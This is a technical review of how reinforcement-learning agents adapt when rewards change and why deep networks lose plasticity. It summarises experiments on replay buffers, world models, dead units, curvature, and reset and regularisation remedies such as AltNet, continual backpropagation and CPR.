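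The part of the model that predicts the next state can still learn from old data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) explains that Dreamer can learn dynamics from data collected under old policies, because the effect of an action doesn't depend on the policy that chose it. After a reward shift, the recorded state transitions are still correct, and only some of the recorded rewards are wrong.

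Discarding all the old data removes the outdated rewards but can also ruin the network's predictions outside the area it is currently learning. A small buffer keeps only recent data, which in phase 2 soon comes entirely from the area around T1. The network then trains only on that area, and interference ruins its predictions elsewhere. DreamerV2 with a small buffer correctly predicted a reward of about 1 for T1 but had completely forgotten the reward for T2, so planning could no longer find it. *Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that ordinary world models also overwrite earlier dynamics when they train on one task after another without the old data. Its example is a robot that forgets the layout of a kitchen while learning that of a living room.

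Wan and colleagues avoided both problems with a simpler model, in which each observation changed the predictions for only a few similar states. Their agent needed no replay buffer to train its model, and it passed the test with the car on a hill. A version with neural networks failed at every buffer size they tried.

### Replacing old data only where new data arrive

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the rule for deleting data. An ordinary buffer deletes its oldest record when it is full, wherever that record came from. Their local-forgetting buffer works as follows:

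1. At the start of training, the agent acts at random, and a separate network learns to place states close together if one action leads from one to the other.
2. Whenever a new record arrives, the agent finds all the stored records from nearby states.
3. If there are already enough of them, it deletes the oldest one nearby and adds the new record.

In phase 2, new visits to T1 therefore replace old visits to T1, while the records of T2 stay in the buffer. In the car task, an agent with this buffer came close to the best possible reward while storing about 30,000 records. An agent with the best ordinary buffer, which held 4.5 million records, failed. In a small grid task, an agent with local forgetting succeeded with about 25,600 records. Agents with the two largest ordinary buffers in that task, which held 900,000 and 1.8 million records, came close to the best reward for a while and then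 got worse.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on sequences of steps, so deleting single records would leave gaps. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues instead kept the sequences and erased only the outdated rewards, so the model could still learn the dynamics from those sequences. Both agents then passed the test with the simulated arm, and DreamerV2's prediction for T1 fell to about 1. However, the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and random behaviour was enough to explore these environments. The method also compares each new record with the whole buffer, which takes longer as the buffer grows.

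In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) gave each group of states its own model as well as its own data. Their agent groups states by reward, which in LoCA consistently produced three groups: the area that gives a reward at T1, the area that gives a reward at T2, and everywhere else. When a reward in one group doesn't fit what the agent has seen before, the agent clears that group's data and retrains only that group's model.

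Keeping three complete models took three times as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. Another version shared one network and gave each group only its own final layers for predicting rewards. It used about as much memory and computing time as an ordinary agent. After the change, it froze everything except the outdated reward predictor. Both versions adapted much faster than local forgetting in the car and grid tasks, and the shared-network version did so with PlaNet and Dreamer too. The advantage remained when Alver and colleagues made the rewards noisy and the area around T1 slippery.

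LoCA suits this method unusually well because its rewards fall into a few clear levels. Both remedies also require the agent to observe the change in reward, so if T2's reward had risen to 8 instead, neither would have helped an agent that always went to T1.

### Newer world-model agents

Several recent tests use DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the successors to the agents in these experiments, but most change something other than the reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapts DreamerV3 to changes in a real model car and leaves reward changes to future work. *Adaptive World Models* (2024) does change the reward, and reports that a standard Dreamer agent failed when the target speed of a simulated running robot changed between episodes. Telling agents which task they faced helped them learn several skills.

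In *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026) tested when DreamerV3 should discard old data. They halved the motor strength of a simulated walking robot and compared a buffer that kept everything with one that kept only the latest 10,000 steps. The table gives the average score over five runs.

| Change to the robot | All data kept | Latest 10,000 steps kept |
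|---|---|---|
| Motors permanently weaker | 177 | 323 |
| Motors alternately weaker and normal | 481 | 290 |
| None | 936 | 735 |

Deleting old data helped only when the change was large and permanent. When the motors were weakened to 60% of their strength instead of 50%, keeping all the data worked better. In separate runs with permanently weaker motors, clearing the buffer once, when the change happened, scored 425, compared with 288 for the moving window and 220 for keeping everything.

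Weaker motors make the old records wrong about movement, but after a reward shift those records are still right about it. Deleting whole records is therefore probably less useful after a reward shift than these results suggest. A designer who can calculate the new reward from the stored states could correct the rewards in the buffer and keep everything else.

It also appears better to discard outdated data than to restart the network that learned from them. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled the gravity on the same kind of robot. Over the next 30,000 frames, DreamerV3 averaged a score of 323 if it discarded old data but kept its network, and 171 if it kept the data but restarted the part of the network that predicts dynamics. The restarted model caught up later. When gravity rose by only 50%, an agent that kept both its data and its network recovered fully.

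A designer can avoid outdated reward predictions by supplying the new reward function directly. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns only the environment's dynamics and plans for whatever reward function it is given. The agent uses a shallow world model that doesn't forget earlier dynamics, and it outperformed agents with deep world models on a series of tasks.

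Even then, the model has to be accurate wherever the agent goes to earn the new reward, which may be somewhere the old policy rarely went. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, trained models in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the others, where the rules of movement were the same. Prediction errors rose in the new rooms when the models received the agent's coordinates, but were much more stable when they received its distances to nearby obstacles. The distances suited this test especially well because identical rooms have the same distances wherever they are in the grid.

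An accurate world model helps only if it changes the agent's behaviour. Dreamer chooses actions using a separate policy network, the actor, trained on experience generated by the world model, rather than planning afresh at each step. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained DreamerV3 on four small grid tasks in turn and kept all the data. Afterwards, the model still distinguished success from failure on the second task as well as before, but the agent's score on that task had fallen to between 0.25 and 0.51 in the three runs, below the pass mark of 0.6.

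Nijjer then froze the world model and retrained only the actor on imagined attempts at that task. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning failed to restore the skill reliably in any of the three runs, even after 20,000 updates. Training the actor to copy the best quarter of its own imagined attempts restored it reliably in all three within 7,500 updates. The experiment shows that an agent can have the knowledge it needs in its world model and still fail to act on it. Because the agent was recovering an old skill, the results don't show how well either method would learn a new reward.

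## How a network loses the ability to learn

A network can also fail to learn a new behaviour from data that show it clearly. This is called loss of plasticity, and more exploration can't fix it. An ordinary training run doesn't separate it from poor exploration. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) points out that a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour determines the data it sees, so an agent that learns badly may also collect bad data. The clearest evidence therefore comes from experiments in which researchers control the data.

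### The primacy bias

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues showed that early training can ruin later learning even when the task never changes. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method that learns from a replay buffer. SAC normally updates its networks once per step. In one version, the agent collected 100 records and made 100,000 updates on them before starting normal training. It still had not recovered almost a million steps later.

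That agent may have collected poor data after its bad start, so a second experiment tested whether the data were to blame. An agent that made nine updates per step performed badly. A newly initialised agent with the same settings, given the failing agent's replay buffer, improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected good enough data but could not learn from them.

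Nikishin and colleagues call this the primacy bias. The agent fits its early experience too closely, which harms the rest of its learning. A replay buffer makes the problem worse because old records have had more chances to appear in training. Suppose an agent keeps every record and, after each step, trains on 256 records drawn at random. By step 1,000,000 it has trained on the record from step 1,000 about 1,770 times (256 × ln 1,000), but on the record from step 500,000 only about 177 times (256 × ln 2).

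### Capacity loss

In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) directly measured a network's ability to learn. They started from the network's current parameters, trained it for a fixed number of steps to match a new target function, and recorded the remaining error. If this error increases with the length of the network's earlier training, the network has lost capacity.

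They first tested this on 1,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The network had to reproduce the outputs of another network with random parameters. After a fixed amount of training, they replaced the target network with a new random one but kept the same images, repeating this for 30 targets. Smaller networks fitted later targets less well, and the smallest declined most. Networks with around a million parameters got better at fitting new targets, so capacity loss also depends on a network's size relative to its task.

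Lyle and colleagues tested three agents that had learned to play Atari games by predicting the value of each action. They took copies of each agent's network from different points in training and trained each copy for 50,000 steps to match a random function of the game screens. Copies from later in training did worse in most games, but only modestly.

### An agent that rotates between games

*Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger losses in an agent that played several Atari games in rotation. The agent was Rainbow, which combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. It played each game for 20 million frames, then moved to the next without resetting its network or replay buffer. It did fairly well on its first visit to each game. On later visits it learned more slowly and usually ended with a lower score, and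 eventually it stopped improving.

Old data can't explain most of this decline, because the buffer held only a million frames and data from the new game filled it within the first 5% of each visit. Abbas and colleagues also found signs of the problem in the network's parameters, which changed only 20% as much on the agent's tenth visit to the game *Alien* as on its first, even though its prediction errors had grown. In an agent that had played only *Alien* for the same number of frames, the parameters still changed 75% as much.

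The agent both forgot and lost plasticity. Each time it returned to a game, it had to relearn the game and did so less well than before. Abbas and colleagues later changed the network in a way that largely restored its ability to learn, but the agent still forgot each game between visits.

Smaller changes harmed learning less consistently. When the agent rotated between modes of a single game, it lost plasticity in *Breakout*, especially in modes that gave the player new ways to control the ball, such as catching it. In *Freeway*, it recovered faster on later visits to a mode and beat its earlier scores. In *Space Invaders*, it kept performing well in all but one mode.

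Abbas and colleagues averaged only five runs in these experiments, because some took 50 days. They also idealised the fresh-agent baseline by reusing the scores from the first visit instead of training a new agent for every visit.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

Dohare and colleagues tested whether networks could keep learning over much longer sequences of tasks, which they built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network used 1,200 images to learn to distinguish two kinds of object, before moving on to a new pair. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a fall in accuracy meant that the network had become worse at learning. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did slightly better than a simple linear network at best, and sometimes did worse.

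In a second test, a network learned to recognise five classes of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, the earlier training made it more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes, it began to fall behind, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting doesn't explain the drop, because the network kept training on the old classes.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. The robot earned reward for moving forward. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor. PPO did well until the first change and then got worse and worse.

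PPO also failed when the friction stayed the same. The robot improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed every attempt. Even in an unchanging environment, an agent's data and value estimates change as its policy improves, so its network has to keep learning.

### Units that stop responding

Most of these networks used rectified linear units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs to get a number u, then outputs u if it is positive and 0 otherwise. When u is negative, a small change to the unit's weights leaves the output at 0, so the gradient for those weights is 0. If u is negative for every input, the unit is "dead". Training cannot change its incoming weights, however large the network's error, unless changes in earlier layers make u positive again.

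Researchers measure inactivity in a network by counting the units that output 0 across a large batch of data. In Abbas and colleagues' game-switching agent, fewer than 1% of the units in the later layers were active by the end of training. This inactivity would explain why the agent's parameters barely changed despite large errors.

Abbas and colleagues tested the explanation by giving each unit a partner that responds to the negated input, −u, so that one of the two is almost always active. The agent then matched or exceeded its first-visit performance on later visits to all five games. The paired units made little difference when an agent learned a single game from scratch, so they were not simply better in general. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) similarly finds that, in supervised learning, methods that stop units from dying greatly reduce the loss of plasticity,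 so dead units are probably one of its causes.

### Features that become too similar

A network's predictions are weighted sums of its features, which are the outputs of its last hidden layer. Suppose two states have features (1, 2) and (2, 4). The prediction for the second state is then twice the prediction for the first, whatever the weights. If a new reward makes the first state valuable and the second worthless, the network can't predict both values correctly until its earlier layers change.

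Feature rank measures how many independent directions the features vary in. Lyle and colleagues collect the features of many states in a table, calculate its singular values (the amount of variation in each independent direction), and count those above a threshold. Dohare and colleagues instead count how many of the largest singular values are needed to reach 99% of their sum. In the example with two states, the rank is 1.

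Feature rank can fall sharply when rewards are rare, as Lyle and colleagues saw in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In games where Rainbow fell short of human performance, the agents with low rank scored less than half the human average. In a version of *Pong* with fewer rewards, one agent began to learn only after its feature rank had recovered. Lyle and colleagues conclude that an agent needs a high enough rank to make progress, but that a high rank doesn't guarantee it.

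This evidence is mostly correlational, and a later experiment suggests that low rank is at most part of the problem. Prakash, He and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, added a reward for high feature rank to the training objective. That reward alone did not prevent plasticity loss in any of their four tests, including the ant with changing friction.

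### Weights that keep growing

A network's weights often grow as it trains, so an update of a given size changes each weight proportionally less. Large weights can also make the error very sensitive to some parameter changes and insensitive to others, so no single learning rate suits them all.

Preventing this growth often helps. When Dohare and colleagues added a penalty for large weights, known as L2 regularisation, their network kept improving over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. Prakash and colleagues found that the same penalty worked in most of their tests but failed in the one that used ImageNet, so its success seems to depend on the details of training.

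Weight growth does not always make a network worse at learning. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports that the weights of a deep linear network grew steadily while the network kept its ability to learn. A linear network has no units that can die, so weight growth might harm nonlinear networks partly by pushing units into states where they stop responding.

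*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues that growing weights and dead units are separate causes of plasticity loss. It identifies another cause in u, the number that determines whether a unit responds. If the typical value of u drifts, performance can suffer even when a penalty keeps the weights small. Layer normalisation holds the mean and variance of u constant, but networks that had it still adapted less well after training on larger target values. Large rewards could therefore leave a value network less able to learn than small ones would, although the network also has to predict them accurately.

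### Directions in which learning is slow

Prakash and colleagues argue that these faults all lead to the same problem, which they describe using the curvature of the loss. The loss is the network's error as a function of its parameters, and curvature measures how quickly the loss's slope changes as the parameters move in a given direction. Each eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, gives the curvature in one direction.

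To show why small eigenvalues slow learning, they analyse a simplified network whose outputs depend linearly on its trainable parameters. When it trains on squared error, the error splits into independent parts, each with its own eigenvalue λ. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies each part by 1 − ηλ at every step, so the share that remains after K steps is

(1 − ηλ)^K

With a learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a part of the error with λ = 1 falls to 0.004% of its starting size, while a part with λ = 0.01 is still at 90%. Only parts with λ above about 0.69 shrink to 0.1% or less. If most of the error on a new task lies in directions with small λ, the network can't learn the task in those 1,000 steps.

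Prakash and colleagues call the loss of large eigenvalues "spectral collapse". In one ImageNet run, the network had a wide range of positive eigenvalues at the start of task 50, but most had fallen close to zero by task 300. Networks tended to be more accurate on a task when they started it with more large eigenvalues. All the methods that preserved plasticity also prevented the collapse.

They also checked whether the later tasks themselves caused the collapse. In one of their tests, each new task shuffled the pixels of the MNIST images in a different way. They proved that shuffling leaves the eigenvalues the same in a very wide version of the simplified network, so the collapse must come from training on earlier tasks.

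The theory gives a better explanation of why small eigenvalues slow learning than of why they become small. In the simplified network with squared error, the eigenvalues stay constant during training, but they can change in classification, where they also depend on the network's current predictions. Spectral collapse may therefore be a more precise description of lost plasticity, and its possible causes include dead units, similar features and large weights.

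### Which causes have stood up to testing

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) tested several proposed causes by looking for learning problems in which they would fail. Higher values of each quantity went with more plasticity in some problems and less in others. For the size and rank of the weights, the direction depended on what the agent observed, and for feature rank and the number of inactive units, it depended on how the environment gave rewards. *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) similarly found that inactive units, low rank, large weights and small updates each failed to explain the loss in at least one setting, and proposed a loss of curvature instead.

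A quantity can cause plasticity loss in some networks without predicting it in all of them. A dead unit can't learn, for example, but a large network may have enough other units to learn well without it. Keeping units active or weights small has restored learning in several settings, which is good evidence that dead units and large weights can cause plasticity loss. The evidence for feature rank is mainly correlational. Curvature has the most consistent link with learning speed, but the methods that preserve it also change the weights or the units, so experiments have not isolated its effect.

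### Noise and the early stages of training

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tracked plasticity throughout training. At intervals, they copied the network that predicts values and gave the copy a small test. They added a different random amount between −1 and 1 to each of its current predictions, trained it to match the results, and calculated

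plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

A network that reduces its error from 0.5 to 0.1 in the allotted steps has a plasticity of 0.8. Every network's predictions start about equally far from the targets, so the scores are easier to compare over time.

In one study, SAC agents trained on three simulated robots for a million steps each, with different amounts of noise added to their observations or actions. In the two hardest tasks with the most observation noise, plasticity fell most very early in training, and noise made the fall worse. On the four-legged running task, most runs that did no better than random behaviour had lost almost all their plasticity.

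The pattern reversed on the easiest task. Noise left the networks more plastic on average, and the more plastic networks performed slightly worse. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that noise kept those agents from settling too early on simple behaviour. In any case, low plasticity does little harm if an agent has already learned everything it needs.

They also found a more damaging failure. SAC trains its value network partly on the network's own estimates of later states, so one overestimate can lead to larger ones. In the running task with high observation noise, the ordinary agent's estimates grew out of control and training never recovered. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite a 2024 study in which Hussing and colleagues attribute the primacy bias to this kind of divergence rather than to overfitting. The two explanations may overlap, because very large targets can reduce plasticity. Either way, Nikishin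 and colleagues' second experiment shows that the failing agent had good enough data.

### When exploration looks like plasticity

*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) challenges part of the evidence from the ant-like robot. A robot's actions are continuous quantities, such as the force at each joint. PPO usually has a network output an average action μ, then adds random variation with standard deviation σ. As training makes σ smaller, the robot explores less.

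A smaller σ also changes the updates. For an action a, the gradient of the log probability with respect to μ is

(a − μ) / σ²

The difference a − μ is typically about the size of σ, so the gradient is about 1/σ, while the curvature is about 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, gradients become about 10 times larger and curvature about 100 times larger. A learning rate that was safe at σ = 1 can make training unstable at σ = 0.1. A narrow softmax policy has the opposite problem of very small average updates.

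Grieco and colleagues prove versions of these relationships for PPO under certain conditions, and show that the curvature concentrates in a limited number of directions. To check the sizes of the effects, they trained a simulated robot arm and reset σ to its starting value every 500 rounds. Gradients and curvature changed with σ at roughly the predicted rates.

They then repeated Dohare and colleagues' experiment with changing friction and recorded σ. PPO's performance collapsed as σ did, and the repairs that had worked best also kept σ larger. When they made standard PPO follow the same values of σ as a run with L2 regularisation, without repairing its weights, it performed about as well as that run.

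Reducing the learning rate alone, in proportion to σ², prevented the collapse, but rewards stayed just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. The agent therefore also seemed to need the exploration that a larger σ provides.

In another test, they trained a robot arm to reach targets, then locked one of its joints. The arm adapted much faster when they reset σ to 1. On a real arm, a policy trained with the reset averaged a score of 0.045 over 50 targets, while policies trained without it averaged about −0.01. The real-world test used only one policy per method.

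Grieco and colleagues say that σ alone can explain why the repairs worked. The matched runs support this for the ant benchmark, but because σ affects both the data and the updates, the runs don't show how much of the problem was lost plasticity. To find out, an experimenter would have to train the old network and a fresh one on the same data with the same σ. The explanation also can't apply to Dohare and colleagues' image tasks, where there was no policy and the networks didn't affect their training data.

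### New data that hardly move the network

In *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-Stationarity*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) propose that a network loses the ability to learn because the agent's objective changes along with its data and value estimates. Each round of training starts from the parameters that suited the previous round instead of from random ones. This can leave the network with fewer directions in which it learns quickly, as in Prakash and colleagues' account. It can also make the gradients very small.

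Suppose the replay buffer holds k episodes (complete attempts at the task) and the network has just reached the lowest possible error on the first k − 1. At that point, the gradients from the old episodes cancel out. The newest episode makes up only 1/k of the data, so

starting gradient = (1/k) × gradient from the newest episode + effect of changed value estimates

After 1,000 episodes, the newest has a weight of only 0.1%. The second term disappears at the last step of an episode, where the agent has no later rewards to estimate. At earlier steps, it may keep the gradient from shrinking as fast as 1/k. The weight of new data also stops falling once the buffer is full and starts discarding old records.

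To counter the decline, Wu and colleagues propose Sample Weight Decay, which trains more often on recent data. It gives each record a weight of

max(minimum weight, 1 − age/T)

and draws records with probability proportional to their weights. If T is a million steps and the minimum weight is 0.1, the agent draws a new record twice as often as one that is 500,000 steps old, and ten times as often as one that is at least 900,000 steps old.

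Drawing recent records more often improved overall scores by 13.7% to 30.1% in tests with several agents on Atari games and simulated robots. When Wu and colleagues instead drew old records more often on one humanoid robot, gradients shrank, scores fell and the network lost plasticity by their measure, which is based on how gradients are spread across the network. Favouring recent data helped mainly in the middle and late stages of training, whereas Bordne and Biedenkapp saw the greatest loss of plasticity early on. The two studies used different measures and may have detected different problems.

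The shrinking weight of new data is not itself a loss of plasticity, because a fresh network trained on the same buffer would also end up fitting mostly old episodes. After a reward shift, many of those episodes would contain outdated rewards, which is another reason Sample Weight Decay might help. Wu and colleagues tested it only on tasks whose rewards stayed the same.

### How much of the evidence concerns rewards

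Few of these experiments changed only what the learner had to predict, and none changed only an agent's reward.

| Experiment | What the experimenters changed during training | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Nikishin and colleagues, early overtraining | Nothing about the task | The agent |
| Lyle and colleagues, random targets | Only the targets | The experimenters |
| Abbas and colleagues, Atari rotation | The game or its mode | The agent |
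| Dohare and colleagues, images | The classes of image | The experimenters |
| Dohare and colleagues, ant-like robot | The friction, or nothing | The agent |
| Bordne and Biedenkapp, noisy robots | Nothing about the task | The agent |
| Grieco and colleagues, robots | The friction, or a locked joint | The agent |
| Wu and colleagues, recent data | Nothing about the task | The agent |

Lyle and colleagues' test with random targets comes closest to a reward shift, because the images stayed the same while the correct outputs changed. But each new target was unrelated to the last. After a real reward shift, many of an agent's old predictions may still be useful, as they were for the model-free agents in the LoCA test. The Atari game modes that Abbas and colleagues used are less like a reward shift, because they all changed how the game worked.

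The experiments with unchanging tasks also show that an agent can lose plasticity while it is still training on its first reward, so its network may already be worse at learning when the reward changes. The likelihood of this depends on the length and type of training. Dohare and colleagues found that plasticity loss is often severe over many tasks but may not occur over a few. An agent that trains briefly on one reward and then faces a single change may therefore still be able to learn well.

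## Restoring a network's ability to learn, and what it costs

A network learns well when its parameters have just been randomly initialized, so most methods for restoring plasticity bring back some property of a new network. They differ in how much of the network they replace and how abruptly, which affects how much useful knowledge they destroy.

### Resetting the network but keeping its data

To counter the primacy bias, Nikishin and colleagues gave agents new random parameters at regular intervals but let them keep their replay buffers. Their schedule for SAC was:

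1. Act in the environment, store every step in the buffer, and train on records drawn from it.
2. After every 200,000 steps, give the policy and value networks new random parameters and clear the optimiser's running averages of past gradients.
3. Leave the buffer alone and return to step 1.

A reset removes dead units, similar features and large weights at once, so the designer doesn't need to know which one caused the problem. It can also remove features that took a long time to learn. SPR, an agent that plays Atari games from images, did best when Nikishin and colleagues reset only the last of its five layers every 20,000 steps. Resetting the whole network clearly lowered its score.

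Resets raised SPR's average score on 26 games from 0.38 to 0.48, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. These averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the results. For SAC on ten simulated robot tasks, the effect of resets depended on the replay ratio, the number of updates per step in the environment.

| Updates per step | SAC | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
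| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |

More updates per step let an agent learn more from each record, but also worsen the primacy bias. Resets prevented most of that harm. With one update per step, there was little harm to repair, and the average score was lower with resets, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

The agent's score drops after each reset because the new network is untrained. In a running task that SAC had already mastered, the score recovered within a few thousand steps because the new network could train on everything in the replay buffer. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agent had to learn almost from scratch.

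### Two networks that take turns

Even a short collapse could be dangerous for a real robot. AltNet, the method that Maheshwari and colleagues propose, avoids it by training two networks on one shared buffer. The active network chooses the actions, while the passive one only learns. At fixed intervals, the passive network takes over and the active one gets new random parameters and becomes passive. The interval is

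steps between swaps = U / (replay ratio × number of networks)

where U is the number of updates each network makes between its own resets. With U = 200,000 and two networks, a swap happens every 100,000 steps at one update per step, and every 25,000 steps at four. In both cases, a newly reset network makes 100,000 updates before it acts.

Maheshwari and colleagues compared AltNet with ordinary resets and with RDE, an earlier method that resets several networks in turn but sometimes lets a newly reset one act. The table gives the average score over all of training, across four simulated robot tasks.

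| Method | 1 update per step | 4 updates per step |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 430 | 409 |
| SAC with ordinary resets | 467 | 565 |
| RDE | 510 | 585 |
| AltNet | 543 | 617 |

Overall, AltNet scored about 38% higher than SAC, 12% higher than ordinary resets and 6% higher than RDE. This score covers all of training, so it penalises the collapses that AltNet was designed to avoid.

Training two networks takes about twice as much computation as training one of the same size. But AltNet did nearly as well when its two networks together had only as many parameters as the single SAC network. Using four networks instead of two did not improve performance further.

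AltNet also worked with PPO, which has no replay buffer. The passive network learned from the data the active one was collecting, and the agent scored nearly twice as high as ordinary PPO on a simulated ant. When PPO was used with ordinary resets, its performance collapsed after each reset because it had no stored data to recover from.

### Shrinking and perturbing the weights

A designer can also move the network only part of the way back to a random start. Shrink and perturb, which Ash and Adams introduced in 2020, does this to every weight. Yuan and colleagues give the rule as

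θ ← (1 − β)θ + βθ_new

where θ is the current weight, θ_new is a new random one, and β sets the strength. With β = 0.1, a weight that has grown to 5 shrinks to 4.5, plus a tenth of a small random number. Shrinking counters weight growth, and the random part makes units less alike and can bring inactive ones back into use.

β is hard to choose. Han, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *FIRE* that a cautious setting fails to restore plasticity, while an aggressive one erases useful knowledge. The rule also treats all weights alike, so it weakens a unit the network relies on as much as one that does nothing.

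### Replacing little-used units

Continual backpropagation, which Dohare and colleagues developed, leaves the useful units alone. Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating a network's gradients. After each ordinary update, the method does the following in every hidden layer:

1. Add 1 to the age of each unit.
2. Update each unit's utility: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights), where h is the unit's output.
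3. Count the units older than m updates, multiply that number by the replacement rate ρ, and add the result to a running total c.
4. If c is greater than 1, choose the unit with the lowest utility among those older than m. Give it new random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights, utility and age to 0. Then subtract 1 from c.

Utility measures how strongly a unit affects the next layer. A dead unit always outputs 0, so its utility shrinks by 1% at every update and it soon becomes a candidate for replacement. The unit that replaces it starts with outgoing weights of 0, so it doesn't affect the network's output until training changes them. Its utility also starts at 0, so without the age limit m, the method would replace it immediately.

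Replacement is usually slow. In one of Dohare and colleagues' image tests, the last hidden layer had 512 units and ρ was 0.00001, so c grew by about 0.005 per update and the method replaced one unit roughly every 200 updates. This removed the whole 5% accuracy deficit an ordinary network had built up by the time it was learning 100 classes, while shrink and perturb removed only part of it.

Continual backpropagation was harder to use in reinforcement learning. On the ant-like robot, Dohare and colleagues had to add a small L2 penalty on large weights because the method alone was very sensitive to its settings.

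### Partial resets over longer training

In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) argue that replacing a unit completely can destabilise training. A unit with low utility may still contribute, so setting its outgoing weights to 0 abruptly changes what the next layer receives. Their method, CPR, combines the gradual change of shrink and perturb with the selectivity of continual backpropagation. It measures a unit's utility by the size of its gradients, divided by the average for its layer.

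Every 1,000 updates in the main test, CPR moved the incoming weights of each unit with below-average utility 1.5% of the way towards new random values and shrank the unit's outgoing weights by 1.5%. Units with higher utility changed less. By CPR's formula, the weights of a unit whose utility is 20% above average change by only about 0.12% in the same way.

McCutcheon and colleagues trained simulated robots with PPO for 400 million steps and changed the friction every 20 million. The table gives averages over 15 runs, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results. The unrepaired agent used Adam, a standard optimiser.

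| Method | Ant, best score | Ant, final score | Humanoid, final score | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 8,034 | −1,921 | 1,737 | None |
| Shrink and perturb | 7,812 | −341 | 3,477 | 5% |
| Continual backpropagation | 7,495 | 5,643 | 2,487 | 15% |
| CPR | 8,380 | 7,494 | 4,611 | 6% |

The unrepaired agent reached a high score on the ant and then lost all of it. With shrink and perturb, the middle half of runs ended with scores between about −2,000 and 7,500. CPR was the only method with no collapses, which McCutcheon and colleagues defined as falls of at least 8,000 points lasting at least 4 million steps.

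Continual backpropagation did better than shrink and perturb on the ant but worse on the humanoid, so neither is reliably better. Over a sequence of ten different robot-arm tasks, continual backpropagation had a final score of 0.100, compared with 0.145 for an agent with the same optimiser and no repair, and 0.200 for CPR.

Exploration may also partly explain the ant results. Grieco and colleagues found that repairs that helped in a similar test also kept the robot's actions more varied. McCutcheon and colleagues do not claim that CPR solves the problem of changing rewards.

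### Pulling weights towards their starting values

A regulariser works throughout training instead of intervening at intervals. L2 regularisation pulls every weight towards zero and can shrink the weights too much. In Dohare and colleagues' ant experiment, they became so small that the agent could not commit to good behaviour. Maheshwari and colleagues also note that this pull sometimes makes features more alike.

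Regenerative regularisation, also known as L2 Init, pulls each weight towards its own random starting value instead:

penalty = α × sum of (θ − θ₀)²

Here θ₀ is the starting value and α sets the penalty's strength. Gradient descent with learning rate η then moves each weight by an extra −2ηα(θ − θ₀), so a weight that no longer affects the loss drifts back to θ₀. The starting values differ from unit to unit, so the penalty keeps weights small without making the units alike.

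L2 Init's pull toward the initial weights also acts on weights the network needs. Han and colleagues first trained image classifiers on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. On two of three datasets, networks trained with L2 Init learned noticeably more slowly than those trained with the researchers' own method, which changes the weights only once. A weaker pull would slow the network's learning less but might not preserve plasticity.

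### Layer normalisation

Layer normalisation stops u, a unit's weighted input, from drifting. For each input, it replaces every u in a layer with

(u − mean of the layer) / standard deviation of the layer

and usually then applies a learned scale and offset. This also limits how large the features become, which helps keep value estimates from growing out of control.

Weights can still grow in a normalised layer. Doubling all the incoming weights doubles every u, and the normalisation cancels the change. But the gradient halves, so an ordinary update changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size. Yuan and colleagues describe a remedy, normalize-and-project, that periodically scales each layer's weights back to their original overall size.

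Layer normalisation and resets help in different ways, but combining them doesn't always work better than resets alone. Bordne and Biedenkapp tested both on their three noisy robot tasks, resetting all the networks every 200,000 steps. Resets plus layer normalisation did worse than resets alone at every level of observation noise they tested. When they added the noise to the robot's actions instead, the combination did better.

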